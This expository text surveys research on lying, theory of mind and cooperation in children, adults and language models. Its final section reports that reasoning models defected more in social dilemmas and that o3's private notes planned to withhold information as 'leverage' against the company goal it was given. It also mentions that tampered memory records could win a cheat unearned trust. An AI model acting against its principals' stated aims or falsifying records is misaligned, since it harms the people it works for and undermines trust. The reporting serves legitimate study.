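Researchers also tested the reverse, whether learning to deceive improves theory of mind. Medical Xpress (2018) describes an experiment with 42 other preschool children in China who didn't yet lie. Over four days, half of them learned to deceive an adult to win treats, and afterwards they did better than the others on tests of self-control and theory of mind. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, consider this weaker evidence than Ding's first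 experiment, because the final test came only a day after the training and may have measured a brief improvement from practice.

Wang and colleagues tested 104 children three times at four-month intervals, starting at an average age of four and a half. After controlling for age, family background, verbal ability and self-control, they found that a better understanding of false beliefs predicted more lying at the next test, but lying more didn't predict a better understanding later. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) found that later lying among 97 younger children was related to knowing that people want different things and that people know only what they have had a chance to find out, but not to understanding false beliefs.

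Two meta-analyses from 2021 found that children with better theory of mind lie slightly more. Most of the combined studies tested each child only once, so they can't show what causes what. Training could still have a large effect despite the small correlation, because once most children in a group know how to lie, whether a particular child does so will depend mainly on other things, such as how much she wants the prize and how she feels about deceiving someone.

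### Kind lies and helping

In one of the meta-analyses, Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind was related about equally to lies that benefit others and to antisocial lies. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (2023), Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the hiding game so that the child's lie won a prize for somebody else. Among 109 children aged three to five, those who better understood false beliefs tended to tell more of these lies too.

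In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether teaching children about other people's thoughts leads them to tell polite lies. The study involved 66 children aged nine and ten. An adult gave each child a disappointing present, such as a piece of crumpled paper, said that she had chosen it herself, and asked whether the child liked it. All 66 had told her the truth in an earlier test. Over four weeks, 32 of them discussed stories about what people think and intend, and the other 34 discussed stories about physical events.

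Two weeks later, the researchers scored each child from 0 to 2, giving one point for saying they liked the present and another for a plausible explanation. The trained children averaged 0.81 and the others 0.21. Six months later, the averages were 0.38 and 0.44, and the gain in theory of mind had also disappeared.

Some of the training stories included selfish tricks. In one, a girl who wants a turn on a swing tells her friend that his mother needs him at home. The children might have learned about lying as well as about minds. But they used what they had learned to spare an adult's feelings, or at least to avoid an awkward moment, whereas Ding's younger children had lied to win sweets. This suggests that the situation determines how children use what they learn about minds, although the two groups also differed greatly in age.

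Wang and colleagues cite research in which children with better theory of mind were more helpful, more popular and less aggressive. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschool children with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. However, other research using such games links theory of mind to more frequent and more skilful lying. All these findings are correlations, so a third factor, such as parents who often talk about feelings, could produce both the understanding and the good behaviour.

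### Bullies and manipulators

Some bullying, such as taking another child's lunch by force, requires hardly any theory of mind. But a child who turns a group of friends against one of its members has to judge what they will believe and whose side they will take. Although children who are good at reading minds are less aggressive on average, a few could still use the ability to do more harm in this second way, even if most used it to get on better with others.

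Skill at reading minds does not seem to be what makes children manipulative. Wang and colleagues describe a study that tested the same children at four and six. Those who lied for gain at four tended to do so at six, but their lying was unrelated to their theory of mind at either age. Wang and colleagues think this kind of lying reflects a lasting characteristic associated with antisocial behaviour. Oesch (2016), in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, similarly reports more antisocial lying among children and adolescents with serious behavioural problems.

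### Ability and motive

These findings fit best with the view that the ability serves whatever motives a child already has. Infants hand adults objects the adults can't reach and point to things the adults are looking for, years before children can pass a false-belief test. The three-year-olds in Ding's study wanted the sweets before they could lie to get them. So children seem to have both helpful and selfish motives early on, and later become better at acting on both.

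The motive isn't enough without the ability. In a study that Gao and colleagues describe, a programme that increased children's empathy didn't lead them to tell more kind lies. Knowing how one ought to behave isn't enough either. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, a paper on children aged four and five, notes that children may predict they will tell the truth when only they could gain by lying, and then lie because the reward is tempting. Children's predictions matched their behaviour more closely when a lie would benefit both them and someone else.

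But ability and motive may not be fully independent. Chimpanzees use what they know about others more readily when competing for food than when someone is trying to help them, so an animal's usual motives may affect what it learns to notice. Understanding others could also change what children want. A child who can imagine how a classmate will feel about losing a toy may be less keen to take it, though she may also be better at persuading him to hand it over.

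Children can also cooperate with one another by deceiving somebody else. Oesch describes a study in which a school class broke the rules when choosing its team for a competition. When an adult later asked about it, the pupils tended to lie to protect the class.

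## Human players: test scores, time to think and cooperation

Like the children who learned to lie for sweets, adults who reason well may be better at getting what they want from other people. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a clever player could do this either by keeping a profitable partnership going or by betraying it at a good moment.

Early evidence linking test scores to cooperation was indirect. Jones (2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from different universities. Cooperation was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But students at different universities also differ in many other ways, so *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014) compared students at the same university.

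### Groups sorted by test score

At the University of Warwick, 130 students took a test of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a person chooses the piece that completes a grid of patterns. When the students came back to play two days later, Proto and colleagues put those with higher scores in one session and the rest in another, without explaining how they had chosen the groups. Students played anonymously within their own session, with a new partner for each game. The table shows the points for each round.

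| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Defect | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. That chance is far above 8 per cent, the minimum at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

For about the first 20 rounds, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated equally often. Then cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent in the high-scoring groups and gradually fell in the low-scoring ones. Over the whole session, high scorers averaged 38.5 points a round and low scorers 33.3. High scorers also chose faster, so they played more rounds and earned considerably more money.

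A larger study, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), involved 792 people and four games. Proto and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. In its version of this game, high-scoring groups ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and low-scoring groups about 40 per cent.

### When the game is likely to end soon

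Proto and colleagues also ran the game with only a 50 per cent chance of another round. In the first study, 60 students played this version, and cooperation fell in both kinds of group. Low scorers cooperated more than high scorers (30 per cent of choices against 17 per cent in one pair of sessions), apparently because some of them kept cooperating with partners who had defected. In the larger study, cooperation was again low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session, where it rose.

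A 50 per cent chance is still well above the threshold, so two players who trusted each other could have kept cooperating. But trusting a stranger had become a worse bet. Suppose a player and a partner each use either grim trigger or constant defection. If the partner always defects, grim trigger earns the player 13 points less than constant defection, because the player gets 12 instead of 25 in the first round.

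If the partner also uses grim trigger, cooperating earns 48 points every round, while constant defection earns 50 once and 25 from then on. Cooperating therefore earns 67 points more over four rounds (192 against 125), but only 21 more over two (96 against 75). This makes grim trigger the better choice in the four-round game if the chance of a cooperative partner is above about 16 per cent, and in the two-round game if it is above about 38 per cent. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, such doubts about a partner appeared to discourage cooperation.

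To see whether players were choosing well, Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies the players used in their last five games. They then calculated what each strategy would earn per round against the other members of the same group.

| Chance of another round | Group | Conditional cooperation earns | Constant defection earns | Share who always defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | High-scoring | 46.9 | 32.7 | 4% |
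| 75% | Low-scoring | 36.4 | 29.0 | 44% |
| 50% | High-scoring | 30.2 | 30.0 | 60% |
| 50% | Low-scoring | 25.2 | 27.9 | 77% |

In the longer games, constant defection was a mistake in both groups, yet 44 per cent of low scorers still did it. In the shorter games, constant defection did about as well as conditional cooperation among high scorers, and better among low scorers. High scorers cooperated when it clearly earned them more and often defected when it didn't, so they weren't simply nicer people.

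These results support the success claim, but the conditions favored it. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner gained only 2 points, and since any round might be the last, no round was a better time to betray than another. The games offered neither the larger prize nor the known last round that Hume's knave would wait for.

### Small lapses that spread

The low-scoring groups began as cooperatively as the others but failed to keep cooperation going. Proto and colleagues think this was because they more often failed to follow their own strategy. They compare this to "goal neglect", which psychologists have studied with a simple reading task. People see pairs of letters and numbers and have to read out any letter on the right. Occasionally a minus sign appears, which means they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores tend to ignore the sign, though people who make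 this kind of mistake can often state the rule correctly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the comparable mistake is to defect just after both players have cooperated. This gains the defector 2 extra points immediately but may lose them 23 in every later round. Participants did this only about 2.5 per cent of the time, but low scorers did it more often than high scorers.

Even small differences in how often players lapse matter. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of a lapse per round, a pair will get through three more rounds without one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent. The betrayed partner usually retaliates, and people who have met defectors are more likely to defect in the first round with their next partner. One person's lapse can therefore affect people who never played with that person.

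If temptation causes the lapses, test scores should matter less in games where nobody gains by abandoning an arrangement that works. Proto and colleagues tried two such games. One was a stag hunt, in which a hunter who leaves a joint hunt for a hare drops from 48 points to 25. In the other, two players scored only if they made different choices. One then got 48 and the other 25, so the fair solution was to take turns getting the higher score. They also tried a second game with a temptation, a form of the snowdrift game in which two players who compromised got 48 each, but one who took advantage of the other's compromise got 52.

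High-scoring groups compromised more often in the snowdrift game, as they had cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, high-scoring and low-scoring groups both soon cooperated almost all the time. In the turn-taking game, the two groups earned about the same. High-scoring pairs were quicker to start alternating, though, and low-scoring pairs more often let the same player have the larger share twice in a row.

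This is mostly what Proto and colleagues predicted, but the turn-taking game is less clear than they suggest. Low scorers seemed more likely to break an established pattern of turns, and the result only just missed statistical significance. Low scorers may make somewhat more slips in any game that requires them to keep track of what to do next. It is also hard to tell a slip from a deliberate choice, because someone who defects after mutual cooperation may have forgotten the plan or may have decided to take 2 points and hope the partner would forgive it.

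Either way, the result gives only limited support to the claim that intelligence includes reasoning about cooperation. A puzzle test with no people in it predicted who would keep cooperating, which suggests that cooperation draws on general mental ability as well as any special social skill. But although low scorers had more trouble sticking to cooperation, they cooperated as readily as anyone at first, so they seem to have understood that it would be good for both players.

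### Agreeable and cautious players

In other sessions, Proto and colleagues grouped people by personality instead. Agreeable people tend to be trusting and concerned for others, and in the first round their groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more than less agreeable groups. The difference became small as the less agreeable groups learned to cooperate too.

Groups of conscientious people cooperated less than other groups from the start, which is surprising because one might expect orderly, self-disciplined people to be good at sticking to a plan. An estimated 31 per cent of people in the conscientious groups began with constant defection, compared with 12 per cent in the less conscientious groups. Proto and colleagues traced this to one part of the trait, cautiousness. A cautious player may not want to risk getting 12 points by trusting a stranger. The finding about conscientiousness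 is less certain than the one about intelligence, because one especially uncooperative session contributed a lot to it and the trait had no significant effect in sessions that mixed people of different personalities.

When the researchers asked about motives, high and low scorers on the intelligence test were also about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The difference in how much they cooperated developed only as they interacted, so a difference in goodwill is unlikely to explain it.

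### What happens when the groups mix

If intelligence helps people exploit others, this should show when high and low scorers play together, since a group made up entirely of high scorers has few easy victims. In mixed sessions of the larger Warwick study, high scorers cooperated more than low scorers and at first earned more, but the two groups' earnings converged by the end. Proto and colleagues take this as a sign that the high scorers weren't exploiting the low scorers.

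*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) studied 214 people in Heidelberg, comparing eight sessions in which players were grouped by test score with eight mixed sessions. Over the first 20 games, low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 per cent less than mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round. High-scoring groups cooperated about 10 per cent more than mixed groups and earned 2.5 points more. Mixing therefore helped low scorers more than it hurt high scorers, and raised average earnings.

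Low scorers made fewer mistakes and learned to cooperate sooner in groups that included high scorers. The high scorers seem to have taught them partly by being strict. After a partner defected against them, high scorers were less willing to cooperate again in mixed groups than among themselves. Dana might similarly overlook a missed turn by a housemate who rarely forgets, but stop cleaning for one who forgets every other week.

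Proto and colleagues explain this strictness with an evolutionary model in which players choose among tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection, but sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their strategy. A forgiving strategy like tit-for-tat can restore cooperation after a mistake, but when mistakes are common, cooperation soon breaks down again, so forgiveness helps less. Constant defection remains the best reply to itself however many mistakes players make. As the error rate rises, populations are therefore more likely to end up with grim trigger or constant defection.

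The model also helps to explain why the Heidelberg results were less bleak than the first ones from Warwick. In Heidelberg, cooperation rose even in the low-scoring groups, though more slowly and not as far. The share of their members who always defected fell from just over 40 per cent to just over 20 per cent as people gained experience and made fewer mistakes. This suggests that low-scoring groups can move away from defection, though they may need longer to do so.

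High scorers in these experiments didn't know who they were playing against. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players became less trusting of less able partners. In one version of the turn-taking game, more intelligent players used the information to try to force the outcome they preferred. Telling people their group's scores hadn't reduced cooperation in the short Warwick games, perhaps because everyone in the room had a similar score.

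### Giving quickly and giving slowly

In all these games, a partner could reward cooperation in the next round. In a public goods game played once among strangers, there is no next round, so a person who thinks it through and cares only about money will contribute nothing. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) asked whether people are selfish by instinct and cooperate through self-control, or cooperate by instinct and become selfish when they think.

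Their ten studies pointed to the second answer. People who decided faster cooperated more. People gave more when made to decide quickly and less when told to reflect. They also gave more after a task that encouraged them to trust their intuition than after one that encouraged careful thought. Some people took a long time and were still generous, according to National Geographic's *Quick intuitive decisions foster more charity and cooperation than slow calculated ones*. Rand's team could find nothing else that set them apart.

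Rand and his co-authors suggested that people make a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life. In a laboratory experiment where cooperating doesn't benefit them, they follow the habit unless they stop to think. If Dana is used to splitting bills with friends she sees every week, she may offer to split one with a stranger on a train before she realizes they will never meet again.

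### The replication

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories in 12 countries (*Registered Replication Report*). Rand helped plan the replication. Groups of four played a public goods game with $4 each, or a similar amount in local money, and the experimenters doubled the pot. The researchers told some people, chosen at random, to decide in less than 10 seconds and others to think for at least 10 seconds.

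When everyone was included, the two groups gave almost the same amount. Those under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more. In the original experiment, the same calculation showed those under time pressure giving 8.6 points more, but the participants came from only one laboratory and the interval was wider, from 1.84 points less to 19 points more.

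The result was very different when Bouwmeester and colleagues left out people who had missed the time limit, as Rand and his co-authors had done in 2012. People under time pressure then gave 10.37 points more, compared with 15.31 in the original study. The dispute is over whether to believe the comparison that includes the people who missed the limit or the one that leaves them out.

The argument against excluding people who did not follow the timing instructions is that it undoes the random assignment. Two thirds of those under time pressure took too long, but only 7.5 per cent of those told to wait answered too soon. Suppose that a third of people are naturally quick and give 70 per cent of their money, that the rest are slower and give 55 per cent, and that hurrying has no effect. Both groups will give 60 per cent on average. But if the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried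 group and keep them in the other, they will compare 70 per cent with about 60, and time pressure will falsely appear to raise giving by about 10 percentage points.

The reason for excluding people who didn't follow the instructions is that including them could hide a real effect if most of the hurried group took their time. This is a fair concern, but correcting for it probably wouldn't produce an effect as large as the original. The instructions changed whether about 27 per cent of participants answered within 10 seconds. Even if the true average difference is 1.86 points, the top of the replication's interval, and comes entirely from those people, it amounts to about 7 points for each of them.

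Even people who missed the limit hurried more than those told to wait. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people under time pressure took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and people told to wait took between 22 and 34. The group under time pressure decided about twice as fast but gave no more. A defender of the original finding could still argue that 13 seconds is long enough to think, or that people had already decided while reading the instructions, which had no time limit.

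Another possible explanation is that experienced participants have learned not to follow their habits in such games. But among people who had never taken part in a similar study, Bouwmeester and colleagues found that those under time pressure gave 2.19 points less. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game did not help either.

A year earlier, Rand had published a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 15,850 participants, which supported the original idea. Across several ways of encouraging intuition or reflection, Rand found that intuition increased cooperation in games where defecting always pays more. There was no sign that researchers had withheld negative results, but the studies varied greatly. For time pressure alone, the effect was 4.3 points when researchers counted only people who had kept to the time limit, and 1.3 points when they counted everyone.

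The two sets of results therefore differ less on time pressure than their conclusions suggest. In both, its effect is close to zero when everyone is included and larger when people who answered too late are left out. Rand's wider result may depend on other methods, such as encouraging people to trust their feelings, which the 21 laboratories didn't test.

### Whether reflection helps when the future matters

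The two lines of research may fit together. If reflection makes people better at pursuing their own interests, it should reduce cooperation in a single game, where giving can never benefit the giver, and sustain it in a repeated game, where it can. Rand already assumes in his explanation that careful thought favours self-interest, and in Proto's results, high scorers cooperated in long games but usually not in short ones.

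The evidence for repeated games is fairly good if a high score on a puzzle test and extra time to think have similar effects, but they may not. Someone who is quick at puzzles can still act on impulse, and a slow thinker with plenty of time may only become more cautious.

The evidence that reflection reduces giving in single games is weak. Hurried players in the replication did not give more. Proto and colleagues also describe a study of single trust games that doesn't fit the idea well. In a trust game, one player can transfer money to another, who then decides how much to transfer back. Players with higher intelligence scores transferred more as first movers. As second movers, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't. They had nothing to gain by returning money, because the game ended there.

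Response times also suggest caution about linking quick decisions with generosity. In the long Warwick games, high scorers took about two seconds longer to defect than to cooperate. High scorers in the short games and low scorers in the long games showed no such difference. After half an hour in which nearly everyone cooperated, cooperating had become routine, and people had to think only when they wanted to defect. This fits Rand's view that habits come from experience. It also means that a fast cooperative choice may result from earlier calculation.

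A direct test would randomly vary how long people think in single and repeated games, and include every participant in the analysis. None of these experiments did both. Researchers have since tested the question on language models, whose reasoning is easier to turn on and off.

But strategy can't account for all the cooperation in these experiments. Among people in the replication who understood the game and were told to wait, average contributions ranged from 44 per cent of their money in one laboratory to 85 per cent in another. They had time to see that they would lose by giving, and they were giving to strangers who couldn't pay them back. Many of Proto's players also cooperated with their first partner before they had any evidence about how others would behave. People seem to start with a good deal of goodwill, whatever their test scores, but in a repeated game it lasts only if enough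 of them can resist defecting to gain 2 points.

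## Language models that reason before they choose

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Researchers can control its deliberation far more precisely than a person's, by having it answer at once or write out intermediate steps first. Companies also train reasoning models, which write out such steps before they answer. Studies that put people under time pressure left it unclear whether reflection makes them less generous, but in 2025 two groups of researchers reported that language models cooperate less when they reason.

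### Giving with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other reasoned first. The models are now old; OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its reasoning model o1 that December. Each model played six single-round games 100 times each. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players had 100 points and could keep them or give them to the other, who then received 200. In the public goods game, four players each kept 100 points or put them all into a pot that doubled. The table shows how many times out of 100 the models cooperated.

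| Answers directly / reasons first | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning can make a language model much less cooperative, but it doesn't always. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google mostly defected where their counterparts without reasoning had cooperated. But DeepSeek's model mostly defected even without reasoning, and Claude mostly cooperated even with it. The Claude result deserves some weight because it comes from one model with reasoning switched on and off, whereas o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways. Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o both ways. It cooperated in 96 per cent of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it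 had to write out 15 steps of reasoning.

Even the reasoning models weren't completely selfish. In the dictator game, a player divides 100 points with a partner who has none and can't respond, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. All four models gave less when they reasoned, but they still gave between 28 and 42 points on average.

Reasoning also affected how often models enforced norms. In one game, a model learned that one player had taken points from another, and could spend 6 of its own points to take 30 from the culprit. GPT-4o did this 98 per cent of the time and o1, a reasoning model, 59 per cent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more than theirs.

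Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58 per cent and settled below 50 per cent, as GPT-4o became less cooperative and o1 somewhat more.

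In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it took an equal share of the pot while paying in less often. But groups with more o1 players earned less. The tactical deceivers in the earlier simulations similarly did well among cooperators and badly among themselves.

### Groups that can punish free-riders

In a repeated game, players can make free-riding unprofitable. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would do so, in experiments run between January and March 2025. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and chose between two groups with separate pots. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the target one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

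Over the whole game, each player would earn 780 tokens if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 600 if nobody contributed or punished.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 100% | 708 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 626 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 686 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 721 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 63% | 70% | 554 |
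| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 644 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 660 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 652 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 597 |

The five reasoning models at the bottom of the table all contributed less than the four others. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one contributed about 92 per cent, which only Llama matched. The contributions of o1-mini fell as the game went on, and its written reasoning often appealed to the Nash equilibrium or the advantages of free-riding. The more cooperative models wrote more about encouraging others to contribute.

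Yet the three versions of o3-mini contributed more as their reasoning effort increased, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning simply made models selfish. They also earned less as effort increased, and punishment is a likely reason. The versions with more effort used it more often relative to rewards, and each use destroys four tokens (one from the punisher and three from the target). This evidence is thin because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high effort.

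### Why recent models defect in one-off games

By 2026, models that answered directly were also defecting in one-off games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning on and off, in four social dilemmas. The recent models defected almost every time, and turning off Gemini's reasoning made no difference. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

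Tewolde and colleagues suspect that companies now train all their models on text that reasoning models have written. If so, a model may have learned the conclusion of a calculation and be able to give it without repeating the calculation. People can do something similar, like the high scorers at Warwick who cooperated quickly once cooperation had become routine.

These models' choices are not enough to show that they are selfish, because Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Similarly, if Dana answers "defect" in a game theory exam, her housemates can't infer from that whether she will clean the kitchen.

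The 2025 results are harder to explain away like this, because the models in both studies had no instructions to be selfish. Li and Shirado told the models only that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction were uncertain. But when GPT-4o broke its decision into steps, one of its lists of steps ended with ensuring its own interests. It may have treated collecting points as its task because the game awarded them. The game with sanctions also lasted 15 rounds, so it didn't reward defection as simply as a one-off game does. Groups of o1-mini earned less than groups of any model without built-in reasoning.

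Models may also recognise a famous game and repeat the textbook answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made this easy by calling theirs a public goods game in the instructions. But when they presented it as a story to Llama and o1-mini, Llama still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly didn't.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide a better check. They gave models a harmony game, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma but has different payoffs, so that cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. A model that only remembered that defection is the rational answer would get this wrong. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated about 60 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which do reason, cooperated every time. These newer models seem to work from the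 payoffs in front of them, at least in a game this simple.

### Help that costs nothing

A model that calculates correctly should have no trouble cooperating when it loses nothing by cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with ten copies of a model working for an imaginary company. Each copy held some pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. The sender of a piece lost nothing by sending it and kept the information. Yadav and colleagues told the models to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate with one another.

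A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting every finished task. The table shows how many tasks the models completed as a percentage of that figure, and what happened when the researchers automated either the requests or the replies.

| Model | On its own | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
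| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

More capable models did not reliably score higher in this game. The correlation between a model's score and its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini.

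In the versions where the other agents' replies were automated, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. Its trouble was with replying to other agents. About 39 per cent of the private notes it wrote between moves included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one note, it wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never included such plans.

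Yadav and colleagues give the same explanation for o3-mini, but the evidence is weaker in its case. Plans to withhold information appeared in only about 0.1 per cent of its notes, and on its own it answered 95 per cent of requests. Its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the researchers automated the requests. Simple unwillingness to share doesn't easily explain why it did so much better when it had to make the requests itself. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

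This study avoids the main problem with one-off dilemmas, because an agent gained nothing by withholding information. It also mostly avoids the problem of a selfish instruction, since the stated aim was the company's revenue. But the agents also saw a list of what each had earned, which may have suggested that they were competing. When the researchers hid this list, along with public notices and the agents' own earlier notes, GPT-5-mini completed 49 per cent more tasks and o3 22 per cent more, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 per cent fewer.

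o3 may have mistaken the office setting for a familiar textbook game. It used words such as "leverage" and "trade" about 27 times in every 1,000 words of its notes, compared with about once for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Holding out for a good price makes sense in a market, where sellers give up what they sell, but in this game it slowed everyone down, including the agents that held out. The behavior looks more like careful reasoning based on a mistaken view of the game than like selfishness.

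A small bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. Telling the agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks at once raised it from 34 to 63. So o3 was able to share, and did so more readily when sharing also earned it a bonus.

The result is some evidence against the definition claim, because o3 did badly at a simple group task despite being strong in other ways. One could reply that this failure shows o3 wasn't generally intelligent. Either way, its other strengths did not guarantee the kind of team reasoning that solves Hi-Lo.

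### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues also tried changing the rules of the one-off games so that a selfish player would have a reason to cooperate. They tested four remedies:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players met new partners each round and could see a record of what those partners had done. A fuller version also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
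- **Mediators:** players could let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone had seen.
- **Contracts:** players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The prisoner's dilemma in this study had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. A mediator can promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then gets 2 if the other does too, and otherwise gets what she would have by defecting herself, so delegating never leaves her worse off. A contract can instead penalize defection, as Hobbes's government does. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that player 2 points, the defector ends with 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

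The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. In the table, 0 per cent is what players would earn if everyone defected, and 100 per cent is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Remedy | Equal mixture of models | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
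| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a remedy, the process drove out the more cooperative GPT-4o and left everyone worse off. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it led to almost complete cooperation. This supports the success claim under suitable rules. The result doesn't depend on goodwill, since the models' written reasoning mostly cited their own gain as the reason to cooperate.

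Reputation worked surprisingly badly, though in theory it can sustain cooperation as well as the other remedies. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Reputation worked slightly worse when the models had more information. They often wrote that they were uncertain what the other player intended. A cautious player might reason that a stranger with a good record could still cheat someone it was unlikely to meet again.

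Some models also earned more than an equal share under contracts. In the mixed population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 per cent on this scale. A player can exceed 100 per cent by defecting against a cooperator or by receiving payments under a contract. A model can therefore help make an agreement that benefits everyone and still earn more than its partners. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent, although its results varied a lot, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

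### Longer memories and longer plans

Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, but they still have to decide how to respond to earlier rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas with copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. They varied how many past rounds a model could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models could see more rounds. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

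A short memory seems to have had the same effect as forgiveness, because a stray defection soon drops out of view when a model can see only two rounds. A model that can see 80 rounds keeps retaliating, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record. Some players in the earlier simulations also used a memory of two rounds to forgive, but these models often used a longer record to keep punishing old defections.

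Liu and colleagues then replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the record wasn't the main problem. A sensible conditional cooperator would do the same if it believed the record. A cheat who could tamper with the record might therefore gain trust without earning it.

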